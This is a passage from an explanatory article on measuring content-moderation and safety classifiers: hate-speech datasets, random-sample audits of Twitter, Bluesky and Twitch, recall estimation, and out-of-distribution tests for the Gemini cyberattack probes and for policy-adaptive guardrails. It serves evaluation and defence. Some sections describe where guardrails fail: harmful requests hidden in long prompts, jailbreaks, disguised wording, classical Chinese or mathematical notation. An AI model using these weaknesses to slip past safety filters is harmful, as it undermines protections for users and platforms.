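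One could object that a correlation that holds across a whole shifted dataset isn't spurious. If users' inputs resemble that dataset, classifier B in the example above does make fewer mistakes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the average doesn't show the harm to the people affected. Both points are right, and the choice of classifier depends on whether the developer can accept more errors for one group in exchange for fewer overall.

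### Prompting a general model instead

A developer can avoid training on crowdsourced data by giving a large language model a written description of the task. The model hasn't picked up a dataset's artifacts from being trained on it for the task, so its scores may fall less on new data. Miller and colleagues found some evidence of this with images. Models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different line, on which accuracy fell less between the old and rebuilt test sets. Their accuracy still fell, which suggests that the new images were also harder.

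If the relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy in use differs for prompted and trained classifiers, a benchmark can correctly rank the classifiers within each kind and still fail to show which kind is better. A trained classifier also has an advantage on the test split of the dataset it was trained on.

Even with this advantage, trained classifiers no longer have a clear lead on some tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared prompted systems with classifiers trained on each test dataset. One of the best prompted systems was Jev, a model that takes instructions in ordinary language but returns a label and a probability instead of text. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.009 lower than the main trained classifier's, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.040 lower to 0.007 higher. GPT-6 Luna, a general language model, did about as well as Jev, while two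 small models with about 2 billion parameters did significantly worse.

There is good evidence that training still helps with hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on several hate speech datasets at once. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on nine datasets, the model generally did better on the left-out dataset than a model given the same instructions without that training. Crowdsourced data can therefore teach a classifier something that applies to new sources. However, the comparison used only one style of prompt, and a different prompt or a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

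Prompting has another advantage when the dataset's labels don't match the policy, because the developer can give the model the policy. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and a similar model, Laya, on five moderation datasets. Two of these required the models to apply the rules of Reddit communities or Facebook's hate speech policy. Jev was competitive with specialised systems and matched or beat them in several settings. On two of the other datasets, the specialised system was Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers that had not been trained on either dataset, so it lacked the advantage of having learned from their labels.

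For each post, Mazzoni and Failla also gave the models similar earlier posts and the decisions on them. This generally helped Jev, but it often made Laya flag more or fewer posts without making it better at choosing which ones to flag. On two datasets, the earlier posts came from the same dataset as the test posts, so some of Jev's improvement there may come from copying how that dataset was labelled, which prompting was supposed to avoid.

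General models can also learn shortcuts in pretraining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best model that could read both images and text scored only 37.9% on questions designed to test for reliance on spurious features. Newer models are much more capable, so this score is a poor guide to how they would do, but it shows that broad training data alone didn't remove the problem. The results of prompted models also depend on the wording of the prompt, and Ren and colleagues cite a study that found large inconsistencies between different language models' moderation decisions.

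It is also hard to find a test set that a general model wasn't trained on. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that prompted image models with higher benchmark accuracy also did better on the subsets where trained models with higher benchmark accuracy had done worse. They don't count this as evidence of robustness, because the prompted models may have been trained on the public test images. To compare a prompted model fairly with a trained classifier, a developer needs recent or private examples from a source that neither was trained on, labelled by people who know the policy.

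## Measuring performance on a sample from real use

A random sample of the inputs a classifier receives has the real mix of topics, writers and classes, unlike a left-out dataset. Such samples are uncommon in hate speech research, mainly because they are expensive to label. When fewer than one message in a hundred is hateful, people have to read thousands of harmless messages to find enough hateful ones to measure performance.

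### A random day of tweets

HateDay, the source of the 0.7% prevalence in earlier examples, is drawn from all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. Tonneau and colleagues removed the retweets and drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets each, or 240,000 in all. Eight samples cover languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four cover countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

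Three annotators read every tweet in a sample and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral according to written guidelines. A hateful tweet attacks people for a characteristic such as gender, religion or political affiliation. Other insults and profanity count as offensive. The annotators practised on older datasets until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. On the real samples, all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, and a majority vote settled nearly all the others.

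Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the total on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers for each language or country on HateDay. They also tested Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw team, and two general language models with 8 billion parameters, which they prompted to label each tweet hateful or non-hateful. They ran the same classifiers on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, the set of functional tests described earlier. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

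Perspective was usually the best of the classifiers, and its results varied greatly between languages:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% (±6.0) |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% (±6.2) |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% (±4.4) |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% (±6.9) |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% (±5.6) |

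The prompted language models did worse than the trained classifiers in most of the samples. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, because each model's score for a tweet was the share of three attempts in which it called the tweet hateful. That allows only four scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. They were also small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

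### How much of the drop comes from prevalence

Average precision depends on prevalence, and the three kinds of test data have very different shares of hateful text. Röttger and colleagues report that 68.8% of the cases in HateCheck are hateful, and the share in *Multilingual HateCheck* is 69.7%. For academic datasets in English, *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) gives a share of 31%. Random scoring gets an average precision about equal to the share of hateful text, so it would get about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay.

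To see how much this matters, suppose a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of the same width, one standard deviation apart. Its AUC is then 0.76 whatever the prevalence, but its average precision is not constant:

| Share of posts that are hateful | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.76 | 87% |
| 31% | 0.76 | 59% |
| 0.7% | 0.76 | 3% |

This imaginary classifier does as well on HateCheck's mix of classes as the real ones did on average. On HateDay's mix it gets 3%, compared with 9.4% for the real ones. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and an average over many classifiers hides the differences between them, so this is only a rough guide. But the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% isn't evidence that the classifiers are worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones than they are with HateCheck's sentences. They may be better at it,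 since HateCheck's harmless sentences were written to resemble hateful ones, and most random tweets don't resemble hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues chose average precision because it suits rare classes, and they mention that their estimates are less certain where hate is rarest. Their conclusion that academic tests greatly overestimate performance in use is correct for anyone who takes average precision as a forecast. But they don't report AUC or test the classifiers on academic data with hate reduced to 0.7% of examples, so we can't tell from the study how much of the drop comes from hate being rarer and how much from the tweets being harder to classify.

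A developer can remove the effect of prevalence by calculating average precision at the same prevalence for every test set. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) describes a way to do this. At each threshold, the developer uses the measured recall and false positive rate to calculate what precision would be at a chosen reference prevalence. Any remaining difference in average precision between the test sets comes from how well the classifier separates the classes.

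### What the classifiers got wrong

Tonneau and colleagues also examined the classifiers' errors, which are better evidence of real weaknesses than the drop in average precision. Offensive tweets were the largest problem, making up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. They outnumbered hateful tweets in the top 50 for English, Arabic, Portuguese, the United States and Kenya. The classifiers seem to react to the insults and swearing that both kinds of tweet contain. A balanced test set would partly hide this weakness because it wouldn't reflect the ratio in real use, which can reach 19 offensive posts for each hateful one.

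Many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, for example by asking who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet they answered.

The classifiers also missed hate against some targets more often than against others. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was more common among the missed tweets than among hateful tweets in general. Political hate makes up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample, but few academic datasets cover it. Hate based on religion was less common among the missed tweets than among hateful tweets in general, also in 10 of the 12 samples.

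Tonneau and colleagues then compared the targets that academic datasets cover with the targets of real hate in each language or country. The closer the match, the higher the average precision (r = 0.76), while the amount of training data available made no significant difference. This suggests that developers should collect examples of the neglected kinds of hate before collecting more of the usual ones. But the correlation is based on only 12 samples, and prevalence could account for part of it, since India had both a good match and the most hate. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% there and 12.3% in the United States, where 0.5% of tweets were hateful. Even if a filter worked equally well in both countries, a precision of 43% at India's prevalence would fall to about 18% at the American prevalence.

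### How many tweets moderators would have to read

In none of the 12 samples could a threshold bring both precision and recall above 50%. Tonneau and colleagues therefore advise against letting these classifiers remove tweets automatically, and calculate what would happen if moderators read everything that a classifier flagged. The share of all tweets that they would have to read is

share to read = recall × prevalence / precision.

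With the best classifier for each sample, reading the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reading the highest-scoring 10% would catch 70% to 90%, except in Turkish, where it would catch only 40%. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, someone who catches 80% of the hate by reading 10% of all tweets reads about 17 harmless tweets for each hateful one. Reading 10% of a single day's tweets would mean reading 19,300 tweets in Kenya and 5.1 million in English.

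These results make the classifiers look better than average precision does. The best classifiers' average precision on HateDay averaged only about 20%. But a classifier that puts 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets in the 10% it ranks highest, and otherwise ranks tweets at random, has an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. The classifiers are useful for deciding which tweets people should read first, but poor at deciding which to delete.

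A platform could probably do better than these estimates, because it also has private classifiers, reports from users and each account's history. It may also care more about how many people see hateful posts than about how many there are. A random sample of posts gives each post the same weight, regardless of how many people saw it.

### The same test in Nigeria

In the earlier Nigerian study, the training data came from the same country and platform as the test data. Tonneau and colleagues trained ten language models on about 4,000 Nigerian tweets, which they had chosen by keyword or with the help of a classifier so that more than a quarter were hateful. Their test data included 30,000 random tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

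Average precision was 73.8% on held-out tweets from the training collection and 20.9% on the random ones. It was highest, at 81.9%, on a third test set of tweets to which at least one of the models had given a high score. Half of those tweets were hateful. One would expect that set to be difficult, since it leaves out the tweets that every model scored as clearly harmless. Average precision rose with the prevalence of hate across the three test sets, and the study gives the rarity of hate as a possible reason for the gap.

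The models ranked in about the same order on all three test sets, so the held-out tweets were a reasonable guide for choosing between them. But a model trained on American posts had an average precision of 84.2% on its own held-out data and only 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. Among other mistakes, it gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

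The results for human review were better than in most of HateDay. Reviewers who read the top 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. Reading ten times as many would raise that only to 76%.

### How many messages to label

The simplest way to measure a classifier's performance in use is to draw messages at random, label them all, and compare the labels with the classifier's decisions. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a sample of 20,000 contains about 140 harmful messages. Only those 140 count towards recall, so a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With the 49 hateful tweets in the Nigerian sample, the margin would be 14 points, and with the 31 in HateDay's Kenyan sample, it would be nearly 18. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

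Keyword searches and user reports help developers find harmful messages quickly, but they don't solve this problem because they find only the kinds that contain the keywords or that users notice. A filter's recall on those messages may be quite different from its recall on the rest.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately

If a filter is already running, its developer can draw one random sample from the messages it flagged and another from those it let through. Suppose it has processed a million messages:

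| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Messages checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful among those checked | 800 | 10 |
| Messages that each checked one stands for | 10 | 990 |
| Estimated harmful messages | 8,000 | 9,900 |

Precision, measured directly on the flagged sample, is 80%. Recall is 8,000 / (8,000 + 9,900), or about 45%. The filter missed more than half of the harmful messages even though only 1% of the unflagged ones were harmful, because there were 99 times as many unflagged messages as flagged ones.

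Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the general formula for searches of large document collections, such as those that lawyers make before a trial. If N₁ is the number of flagged items and p₁ the share of the checked ones that are harmful, and N₀ and p₀ are the same for unflagged items, then

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀).

The formula is an example of weighting by sampling probability. Each flagged message had a one in 10 chance of being checked, so it gets a weight of 10. Each unflagged message had a one in 990 chance, so it gets a weight of 990. Pooling the 2,000 checked messages without these weights would give a recall of 99%, because the filter caught 800 of the 810 harmful messages among them. The same weights can be used to estimate any other measure. In this example, they give a prevalence of 1.8% and a false positive rate of 0.2%.

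Finding ten missed messages in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a true share of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or between 4,800 and 18,100 missed messages in total. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 30% to 63%. The 800 flagged messages add very little to this uncertainty.

A simple random sample of 2,000 messages would have given about as good an estimate of recall, but it would have contained only about 20 flagged messages. Its margin of error for precision would therefore have been nearly 18 points, compared with 2.5 for the two-part sample. A developer who cares more about recall can check more unflagged messages. If the shares stayed the same, checking 200 flagged and 1,800 unflagged messages would narrow the range for recall to about 34% to 58%, and the margin of error for precision would still be under six points.

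### When a small sample finds no misses

Webber warns that a small sample of unflagged items may contain nothing harmful, which makes recall look perfect. This gives people who test their own systems a reason to check as few unflagged items as possible. If none of the 1,000 unflagged messages in the example had been harmful, the true share could still have been as high as 0.3%. That would mean about 3,000 missed messages and a recall of 73%.

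Small samples also give estimates of recall that are too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't return. True recall is 25%. If people check 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is 100%.

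The usual symmetric margin of error is unreliable in such cases. Webber tested several alternatives and recommends a simulation. A computer draws a plausible total number of harmful items for each part, given what the sample contained, and calculates recall from the two totals. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results is the range to report. For the filter above, the range is about 31% to 61%.

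### Reducing the number of labels

The rarer missed messages are, the more labels a developer needs to estimate their share of unflagged messages. Estimating a share of 1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires labeling about 9,500 randomly chosen unflagged messages. For a share of 0.1%, the number is about 96,000.

The Digital Services Act, a European law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. This led Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) to look for a cheaper way to measure performance. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, they argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead of ordinary accuracy. They ran a crude filter, which removed any comment containing one of ten words, on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The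 filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

Their method for estimating recall divides the unflagged messages into groups, or strata:

1. Score every unflagged message with a second classifier.
2. Sort the messages by score and cut the list into groups of equal size.
3. Label a few random messages from each group.
4. Use these to decide how many more to label in each group, taking more where harmful and harmless messages are mixed and fewer where nearly all are of one kind.
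5. Multiply the harmful share in each group by the group's size, and add up the results.

In simulations on the news-site comments, the best version needed up to half as many labels as a simple random sample. A bad second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people make the final decisions and the last step weights each group correctly.

The saving is less certain when harm is very rare. The group with the lowest scores may hold hundreds of thousands of messages, and a developer will be tempted to check only a few of them. If each checked message represents 2,000 messages, finding a single harmful one adds 2,000 to the estimated number of misses. Leaving that group out would be worse, because it contains the harmful messages that neither classifier recognises.

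### An audit of Bluesky

Outsiders can seldom take such samples from a large platform, but the social network Bluesky publishes both its users' posts and its moderation decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines the labels that Bluesky's own moderation service attached to posts in 2025, such as "porn", "threat" or "rude". Depending on the label, the app hides the post, puts a warning in front of it or just shows the label.

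The service's software checks images and usually labels sexual or violent ones within seconds. People apply labels such as "rude", "threat" and "intolerant", typically more than a week after the post appeared. The results therefore describe a whole moderation system rather than a single classifier.

Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and another 1,000 at random from everything posted that year. Two of the authors judged whether each post was harmful, and a third decided when they disagreed. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts, a precision of 0.837. They found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 0.222.

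The precision figure needs weighting before it can describe the service as a whole. Singh and colleagues took about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although some labels are hundreds of times more common than others. Four of the nine show the difference:

| Label | Posts with this label | Posts checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 111 | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 111 | 85.6% |
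| Rude | 219,712 | 112 | 50.9% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 111 | 91.9% |

Each porn post in the sample stands for about 66,000 others, and each self-harm post for about 92. Weighting all nine labels this way gives a precision of about 95%. The unweighted average, 83.7%, measures how precise the service is for a typical label. Neither average describes the rudeness label, where the authors disagreed with the moderators half the time.

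Recall needs no weights, because every post had the same chance of being in the random sample. But with only 27 harmful posts, true recall could be from about 10% to 40%. Ten of the 27 were kinds that software usually labels, and it had caught six of them. The other 17 were kinds that people label, and nobody had labelled any of them. Moderators usually see only what users report, so a better image classifier would not help them find those posts.

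Singh and colleagues also investigated why the software misses images. They took 336 posts with automatic labels and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Two annotators independently judged 36 of these unlabelled posts to be harmful. In 22 cases the image classifier's score was just below the threshold, and in the other 14 Bluesky's published rules didn't include the category with the high score. A search like this is an efficient way to find out what needs fixing, but it can't replace the random sample, because posts chosen for their similarity to known cases can't be used to estimate how common misses are overall.

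### Sending test messages to Twitch

On most platforms, outsiders can see neither the full traffic nor the moderation decisions. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, which screens live chat on the video site Twitch. They set up private channels and used programs to post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

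AutoMod's overall recall matches Bluesky's 22% only by coincidence, because it was measured on test messages and not on a sample of Twitch's traffic. Its recall was 41% on one of the datasets, 19% on another, and only 6% and 7% on the two that contain implicit hate, which avoids slurs and works through stereotypes and insinuation. The overall figure depends on how many messages came from each dataset. If most hate on Twitch consists of slurs, AutoMod's recall there could be far higher than 22%.

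The test is better at showing how AutoMod makes its decisions. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs for them. AutoMod then blocked every one. They also had a language model write harmless sentences that used sensitive words to teach or to encourage, which Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of those at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These two checks work like functional tests, and they show that AutoMod relies heavily on particular words. Someone at Twitch would have to draw a random sample of real chats to find out how often this leads to mistakes in them.

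### Problems that a random sample doesn't solve

A random sample gives the right mix of inputs, but people still have to label it correctly, and even a low rate of labelling errors greatly distorts measured performance when a class is rare. Suppose the moderators in the worked example mislabel 0.5% of harmless messages as harmful. About five of the ten apparent misses are then harmless, and the true recall is about 62%, not 45%. A second person can check ten messages in a few minutes, so it makes sense to review every message that a moderator marked as harmful but the classifier didn't flag. Harmful messages that the moderators overlooked are harder to find, and they make recall look too high.

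Missing context is a common cause of wrong labels. On Bluesky, the authors agreed with the service about 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies. They judged each reply without seeing the post it answered, which Bluesky's moderators may have been able to see. Some of the service's apparent mistakes are therefore probably labelling errors by the authors. Labellers should see as much of the conversation as the people who enforce the policy do, even if the classifier receives only one message.

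Privacy is more of a problem for guardrails than for classifiers of public posts, such as those on Twitter or Bluesky, because staff often aren't allowed to read the private conversations a guardrail screens. A company can ask users for permission and sample only from those who agree. The estimate then applies only to those users, who may be less likely than others to send harmful prompts.

Recall will also look too low if moderators removed some harmful posts before the sample was taken, because the sample will lack many of the filter's successes. The tweets in HateDay came from a collection that recorded each one about ten minutes after it appeared, which left little time for moderation. Singh and colleagues collected Bluesky's posts later and couldn't retrieve those that had already disappeared.

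Finally, a sample goes out of date. HateDay covers a single day, and Twitter changed owners the following month. Topics, slang and targets change with the news, and people trying to get past a filter change their wording once they learn what it blocks. Repeating HateDay often would be expensive, since having three annotators label each of its 240,000 tweets takes 720,000 labels. A two-part sample of 2,000 messages costs far less to label, so a developer could afford a new one every few months.

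## Designing an out-of-distribution test for a safety classifier

Developers have no sample of real traffic before release, and even a large sample contains few examples of rare or new inputs. So they also need an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data that differs from the training data in known ways. To build one, they have to predict how inputs in deployment will differ from the training data and collect examples of each difference.

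### Start with the intended use

Before collecting any data, the developer should write down:

- who will send the inputs, and in which languages and dialects
- what form the inputs take, such as single messages, conversations or documents
- how long they can be
- what counts as a violation, with borderline examples
- what a missed violation and a false alarm each cost.

The form of the inputs is easy to overlook. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniGuard* that the same harmful request can reach a guardrail as a prompt, as part of a conversation or in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. In their tests, a guardrail built for agent logs did best on those but worse when it had to apply a written policy. Another, trained to detect policy violations, did well on one policy benchmark but failed on agent logs.

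The pass mark can be based on the share of harmful messages the filter needs to catch and the number of flagged messages moderators can read. Suppose a chat service carries 100,000 messages a day, of which 700 are harmful, and its moderators can read 3,000 flagged messages a day. To catch 80% of the harmful messages, the filter has to flag 560 of them. That leaves room for 2,440 false alarms among the 99,300 harmless messages, a false positive rate of about 2.5%. The filter from the first worked example, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, would flag about 5,600 messages a day, nearly twice as many as the moderators can read.

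### Give each shift its own test set and pass mark

The differences between this description and the training data are the shifts to test. If users can paste in documents and the training examples are all short, length is one of these shifts. Each shift needs its own test set, which should differ from the training data in as few other ways as possible so that a failure has a clear cause. Each test set should contain both harmful and harmless examples, because a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score on harmful examples alone.

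An average across test sets can hide a failure on one of them, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so each test set also needs its own pass mark. The developer should set these marks before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to lower them.

### The data for Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives a detailed example of an out-of-distribution test. Its probes detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt. The research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

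The team used nine kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless: short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful: conversations that turn into attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
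| Harmful: requests inside very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: requests with known jailbreaks added | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: requests that a language model disguised | No | No | Yes |

The team used the validation data to choose the threshold, and no prompt appears in more than one column. Even the ordinary short prompts differ between columns. The training ones came from one Google product, and the validation and test ones came from another, with all the coding prompts kept for testing and no other kind used there. The team therefore couldn't fit the threshold to the test distribution, just as a developer can't fit one to inputs that users haven't sent yet.

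The harmless security questions are "hard negatives", harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. One is about how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax data breach got in. Like HateCheck's harmless sentences with profanity, these questions keep a probe from doing well just by recognising the topic.

To make the harmless long prompts, the team took coding requests from real users and added public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They made the harmful long prompts in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Because both classes contain the same kind of padding, a probe can't tell them apart by length.

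Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of the validation error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the probes missed too many. They report results for both weights.

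### Why the probes missed attacks in long prompts

The table gives error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short requests | Missed, long prompts | Missed, conversations | Missed, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
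| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, highest score | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention, best short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe averages its scores across all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens is only 1/9,000 of what is averaged, so the probe missed nearly all attacks of this kind.

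An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this helps less as prompts get longer. Suppose each token in a harmful phrase gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Ten such tokens make up 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried using the highest token scores instead of an average, a design they call MultiMax. Padding a prompt doesn't lower its highest scores, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scores high enough to trigger a flag, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for a prompt of 900,000. When the team applied this rule to a probe trained with ordinary attention, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

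The probe they selected for further experiments calculates a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This makes one unusual token less likely to trigger a flag, while a short harmful passage still stands out. On long prompts, the probe did almost as well as an attention probe trained on such prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

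These results also show that a combined score can hide serious failures. The ordinary attention probe had a weighted test error of 3.53%, lower than the 5.35% for a probe trained with MultiMax, yet it missed about seven in eight long attacks. The MultiMax probe missed almost none of them but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. With a separate pass mark for each column, both probes would have failed, the ordinary one for missing attacks and the MultiMax one for flagging harmless prompts.

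Long prompts influenced the design of some probes in the study, so they were not an entirely new test for those probes. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to search through about 2,500 designs. The best had a test error of 2.53%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64%, but the search had used some long prompts as feedback. The team also designed its own new probes in response to poor results on long prompts, so both improvements still need to be tested on new long prompts.

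### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade combines a cheap classifier with an expensive one. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues used, the cheap classifier is a probe that scores each prompt. The system lets through prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and fewer than one prompt in ten went to Flash.

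The saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, because the margins of error overlap and the team chose the best setting using the test results. The two classifiers make different mistakes, so a gain is still plausible. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short questions about security, compared with 14.1% for Flash, but it missed twice as many disguised requests.

A cascade can't correct a mistake that the probe makes with confidence, because the prompt never reaches the language model. Developers should therefore also test a classifier's confidence on each kind of input. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a guardrail is 95% confident on a group of answers and correct on 60% of them, the gap is 35 points. Every public guardrail that Pham and colleagues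 tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar type of input.

### What the Gemini probes left unsolved

The selected probe still missed 26% of the conversations that turned into attacks. It was trained on only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help. It also missed 42% of the disguised requests, compared with 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

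The study covers one kind of misuse and tests only prompts, not the model's answers. Some of its test sets were small. The error rates for harmless conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained 61 conversations. The selected probe's false positive rate of 11.5% would then be seven out of 61, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%, so a test set of that size can't show whether the probe meets a pass mark of 10%.

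### Policies absent from training

A filter may also have to enforce rules it wasn't trained on, because a platform changes its policy or a new customer has a different one. One policy might allow nudity in medical images while another bans it completely. Some guardrails accept a written policy along with each input, and developers can test these on policies left out of training. The clearest example is work on images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained a guardrail on one policy and tested it on others, with five policies in all. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 28 policies, 12 of them absent from training.

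| | F1, familiar policies | F1, new policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion parameters | 85.6 | 47.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 |

People and Gemini 3 Flash, which hadn't trained on the familiar policies for this task, both did slightly better on the new policies. So the new policies don't seem inherently harder, and the two trained guardrails probably did worse on them because of their training.

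F1 can also make a guardrail look better than it is. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9 on the familiar policies, but its accuracy was 50%. Blocking every image gives an F1 of about 67 when half of the images break the policy. Song and colleagues therefore also used a measure like the consistency score for contrast sets, which requires a model to judge the same image correctly under two policies that call for opposite decisions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 2.0 on this measure for familiar policies. The larger PolicyShiftGuard scored 73.8 on familiar policies and 70.4 on new ones, so its decisions still changed correctly with the policy in most cases.

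Song and colleagues had trained the guardrail on matched pairs of this kind, using separate images and policies. This extra training raised the larger guardrail's F1 on new policies from 57.9 to 67.0 and lowered its F1 on familiar policies by one point. For a text filter, a developer could take a message that quotes a slur to condemn it, and pair that message with two policies, one that bans all slurs and one that allows such quotations.

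### Threats that appear after release

Another way to get unfamiliar test data is to wait for new threats to appear in use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor put into use on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, they picked six new threats from its traffic and updated the guardrail after each one. Some were known harms in a new form, such as requests written in classical Chinese. Others were new kinds of content, such as advice to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could cause an explosion.

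| New threat, in order | F1 just before the update | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play requests | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updating the guardrail on earlier threats gave only limited protection against later ones. After five updates, its F1 on the sixth threat was 68.7, compared with 58.0 for the original version. This weakness did not show up in its average F1 on six public benchmarks, which was 85.3 at the start and 86.5 just before the sixth update.

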